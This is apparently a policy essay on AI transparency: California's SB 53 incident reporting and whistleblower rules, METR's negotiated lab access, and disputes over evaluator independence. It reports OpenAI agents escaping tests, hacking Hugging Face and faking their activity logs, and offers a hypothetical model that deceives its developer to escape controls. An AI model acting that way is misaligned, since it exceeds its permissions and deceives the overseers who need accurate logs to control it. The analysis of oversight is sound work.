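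If one of Heron's models escaped from a test and did $200 million of damage to a supplier's computers without hurting anyone, Heron would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company to get around its controls. The deception would have to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it would have to materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to an independent investigation described by Mission Local, so someone could argue that they came close to meeting these conditions. But the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies.

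The developer also has to notice the incident, and a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery can't make that happen sooner. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. July's events suggest that it doesn't yet.

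It is hard to tell how well companies have complied with the rest of the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a new coding model without following its own safety framework, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Before SB 53 a framework was only a promise. The law has given critics a stronger complaint when a company ignores its framework, but it has also given companies a reason to promise less in it.

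California has also used its ordinary investigative powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company for misleading and endangering the public, as the department announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

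California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). This is only the state's account so far, but if it is accurate, a company can resist even a direct legal demand for months.

### Charity tax returns and whistleblowers

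Most safety nonprofits don't train frontier models, so these laws don't affect them. But those in the US report their revenue, spending, grants, board members and the pay of top staff on Form 990, a public tax return. The law makes a charity disclose more as it grows. Charities that normally take in $50,000 or less file only a short electronic notice, somewhat larger ones can file a shorter version of the return, and the rest must complete the full one.

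MIRI stayed open about its finances while making its research secret, but the law required some of that financial openness, which affects how much we can learn from its case. MIRI did publicly name its largest donors, which charities like it don't have to do. Its tax returns contain little about research, and the public may not see them until well over a year after the events they describe.

Employees can reveal information that mandatory disclosures don't cover. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and normally share the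 reports with directors every quarter.

The protection doesn't cover talking to journalists, and it applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learned of a hidden incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The definition of an eligible employee also doesn't mention former employees, such as those who signed OpenAI's exit agreements.

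### What METR negotiated

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, has obtained far more information than any of these laws requires companies to publish. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

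Cotra, who works at METR, described the negotiations in July. Every question in METR's questionnaire for the companies had to have an obvious connection to the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. METR could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said they did not use such designs. But asking a company to describe its training process in detail wasn't allowed, which made it hard to discover risks that METR hadn't already thought of.

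Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once more people could read it, they raised many points the small group had missed. Confidentiality therefore made the analysis worse as well as keeping facts from the public.

Companies can also refuse this kind of access. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessments, including partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. It lists no company involvement in METR's work on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which METR could assess without permission because anyone can download the weights. METR accepts no payment for any of these assessments.

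The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, also relies on companies' cooperation. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. Access can also be incomplete. The institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026), and companies have no obligation to act on what it finds.

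Technology can protect both sides' secrets during an outside review, but the results may still stay private. In a 2026 trial, the evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the test questions. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and published no safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Who decides what evaluators publish

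In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

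The companies worried about trade secrets, especially when evaluators work inside a lab and might take what they learn to a rival. One proposal was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar anyone from evaluating two labs at the same time. Both are reasonable precautions against leaks, and neither requires giving the lab control over a report's conclusions.

Another person told Reuters that what labs consider important trade secrets can overlap with the information evaluators need to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose an evaluator finds that Heron's monitoring misses a third of its models' attempts to break the rules because of how it selects which actions to check. Heron could fairly call the selection method a trade secret, but without it readers couldn't tell whether the problem was easy to fix. If Heron also removed the one-third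 figure, they wouldn't know there was a problem.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details. It also said evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8, according to Stan.

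Redactions do less harm when the evaluator can describe them. After METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of its staff, listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist OpenAI had filled in, and said that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR's description of the redactions, rather than OpenAI's. A right to approve the report is much more dangerous because a company can use it to delay or stop a conclusion it dislikes. OpenAI had a similar power over Epoch AI, which needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid for FrontierMath.

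### The case for publishing the evidence

Because companies' safety claims are so vague, Cotra argued in September 2026 that the debate about verifying them was premature. None of the companies even covered all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thought the more urgent need was for companies and outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Cotra expected three benefits:

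- Companies could learn from each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons.
- Outside scientists could help to set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress.
- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, it is hard to tell whether it was careful or just friendly to the company.

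The first benefit also leads to the main competitive objection, because a lab that spent heavily on its safety methods would be helping competitors that had spent nothing. Requiring every lab to publish would be fairer, since each would also learn from the others, but companies in countries without the rule could read what was published without disclosing anything themselves. Cotra conceded in July that complete transparency about research would cause the companies to lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States to lose much of its lead over China.

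Disclosure could also weaken security. A detailed account of how a lab monitors its AI agents could help an attacker avoid detection, and future models might learn from it too. A reader of Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* complained that everyone wants accountability without leaks to other labs or hostile states, but few people explain how to achieve both.

These objections justify withholding some methods but are weak reasons to hide how often a safeguard failed or what an evaluator concluded. Cotra doesn't ask for full disclosure either. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

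A duty to publish evidence could discourage companies from collecting it, because a lab that runs ten tests and fails three looks worse than one that runs none. SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because it requires summaries of the assessments a company carries out under its own framework. Also requiring a minimum set of tests would make it harder for companies to avoid finding unfavorable results.

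### Governments keep secrets too

Information sent to a government may not reach the public. The Trump administration declined to publish its framework for the security of advanced AI models. Prominent groups on the left and right asked for its release in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, later filed freedom of information requests for the framework, and that a group of Democratic senators demanded access.

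Some secrecy about testing is sensible, since a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. Hiding which models the government tests, or what happens when one fails, is much harder to justify. Weber's argument that officials extend secrecy beyond its practical uses applies at least as well to regulators as to labs. Government secrecy also makes the companies harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell what conditions the government set or whether a lab met them.

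### Which duties have changed behaviour

There is little evidence so far that the new laws have made frontier labs more open. When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. They were also publishing system cards. The law mostly requires these companies to continue what they were already doing, so it will matter more if one of them later wants to stop.

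Google may be an exception, since it began publishing model cards more promptly in November 2025, after the EU's duties had begun and California's governor had signed SB 53. But British lawmakers had also criticized its earlier delay, so the laws may not be the reason.

AB 2013 has mostly produced formal documents. SB 53's incident reports might contain more, but the public can't see them, and the law missed the most notable incident of its first year. METR got more useful information by negotiating, though only from companies that agreed to take part.

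The charity tax return is older than any of these laws and has revealed more. Every large charity must answer the same questions each year, so readers can compare the answers. Willison used these returns to trace the changes in OpenAI's mission statement. SB 53 lets each company choose how to describe its risks, which makes such comparisons difficult. California could instead require every large developer to publish, each year, how many times its models got around their controls during internal use. Companies would argue about what to count, but publishing the number would reveal very little that a rival could copy.
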